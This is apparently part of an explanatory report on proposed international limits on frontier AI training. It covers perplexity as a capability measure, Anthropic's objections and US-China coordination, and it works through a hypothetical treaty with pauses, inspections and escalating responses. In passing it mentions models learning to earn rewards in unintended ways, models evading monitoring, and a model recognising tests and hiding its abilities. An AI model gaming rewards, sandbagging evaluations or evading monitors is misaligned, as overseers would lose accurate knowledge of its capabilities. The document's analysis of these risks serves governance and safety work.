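Altman and Brockman favour measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text after its main training stage, before developers train it for particular tasks. Lower scores are better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the correct next piece about a 40% chance. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models developed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once scores fell below 0.8. He thinks perplexity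 will remain informative after developers outgrow today's benchmarks.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed the data but argued that perplexity cannot serve as the limit by itself, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

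| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned any model scoring below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan adds that developers could manipulate the measure. A limit on it might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to earn rewards in unintended ways.

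Perplexity is also difficult to compare between companies. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores depend on how a developer splits text into pieces and what data it uses. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Other developers can't run that test unless OpenAI shares the sample, and then they could train on it. Two rival states would need a neutral body to keep the test data secret.

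Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, resident auditors and a waiting period. This combination is more complicated to negotiate than a single number but harder to evade. Perplexity might still serve as an early warning, since developers can measure it before later stages of training add new abilities.

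Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a 2023 American executive order. An international limit set at that level would therefore miss many of the models it ought to cover.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had announced any agreement to limit frontier AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a useful precedent, but it places no limit on training. The incident-notification system that the two countries have been discussing would help more directly, because if A saw something alarming in one of B's data centres, it could ask B for an explanation before doing anything else.

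Amodei's September essay included coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps, after outside evaluators and coordination among democracies. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insisted China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and backed tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) describes China's concern that American AI leaders are coordinating to stop it from catching up.

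That suspicion is understandable, because China would be slowing down while the United States kept its lead and made it harder for China to buy chips. Such an offer gives China little assurance and no obvious share in the benefits. To get China to accept limits, the United States would probably have to offer something China values, such as access to some chips or a guaranteed share of AI-developed medicines and other technology. Chips would be more tempting, but they would also shorten China's breakout time.

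### One limit from beginning to end

The following example combines parts of these proposals. Its numbers are invented. States A and B agree on four terms:

1. Neither trains a model that scores above a cap on a shared set of tests, and neither uses a new frontier model to build more capable ones for 90 days.
2. Each places a tenth of its frontier chips in a neutral country, where researchers from both states use them for safety work. A state that breaks the agreement can lose its chips.
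3. If one state raises an alarm, the other pauses the suspected run for up to three weeks while inspectors visit. If the alarm proves false, the accuser pays for the lost time.
4. The cap rises by one step when monitoring methods catch 95% of deliberately planted misbehaviour in the best existing models, both states have repeated the result, and their developers have adopted the methods.

A and B also promise not to attack any project that complies, and they set up a fund to share medicines and other technology developed with AI.

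Seven months later, A's monitors notice that chips in one of B's commercial data centres are exchanging data as they would in a large training run. The run began three weeks earlier. A calls B on the hotline, and B says a company is updating an ordinary product. B pauses the run the next day.

Inspectors arrive within a week and find that the company is training a much larger model than it declared. The half-trained model is already close to the cap. The company has also been using its newest model to design this one without waiting 90 days. B's government says it didn't know. B deletes the model, forfeits a quarter of its chips in the neutral country and accepts extra inspections of the company for six months. A does not sabotage anything, because B has corrected the breach.

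If B had refused to pause, the neutral country would first have locked all the chips B kept there. Two weeks after the alarm, A would have stopped exporting chip parts to B. After 30 days, A would have sabotaged that run and nothing else.

Safety research continues in the neutral country throughout the dispute. After fourteen months, researchers show that their methods catch 96% of planted misbehaviour, up from 80% at the start. Both states repeat the tests, developers spend four months building the methods into their systems, and the cap rises by one step in month 18. If the cap had had a fixed end date, it might have expired before developers adopted the methods.

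If researchers learn at the rate used earlier (λ = 0.2 a year), fourteen months of work would give a 21% chance of safe AI. If the dispute in month seven had closed the laboratories for good, the chance would have been 11%.

| Stage | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| Declared limit | B trains at an undeclared site, or a model recognises the tests and hides its abilities |
| Alarm | A raises false alarms to slow B down or learn its secrets, and can easily afford to pay for them |
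| Pause and inspection | B keeps a copy running elsewhere, or calls the building a military site and refuses entry |
| Response | The neutral country is afraid to lock the chips, or B finishes before A reaches sabotage |
| Safety research | Researchers discover methods that also make AI more capable, and both states take them home |
| Relaxation | One state blocks an increase that would help the other, or the methods fail on the next generation of models |

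The pause is probably the most valuable of the four terms, because it stops the run while both states find out what is happening. Without it, A's response could come too late. The run was three weeks old when A noticed it, so sabotage 30 days after the alarm would come on day 51. That would leave A about a month to spare if B needed twelve weeks to break out, but if B needed only six, it would finish nine days before A acted. A could shorten the sequence, but then an innocent company would have less time to explain itself.

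Relaxing the cap involves a similar choice. If both states have to approve each increase, the one that benefits from the freeze can prolong it. If the cap rises automatically when the methods pass, a flawed test could let through a dangerous model. A and B could borrow the snapback rule from the Iran agreement, so that the old cap returns when either state reports serious new evidence of danger, unless both vote to keep the higher one. If the old cap returned, they would have to lock away any model trained under the higher cap, and each would have to trust that the other had not kept a copy.
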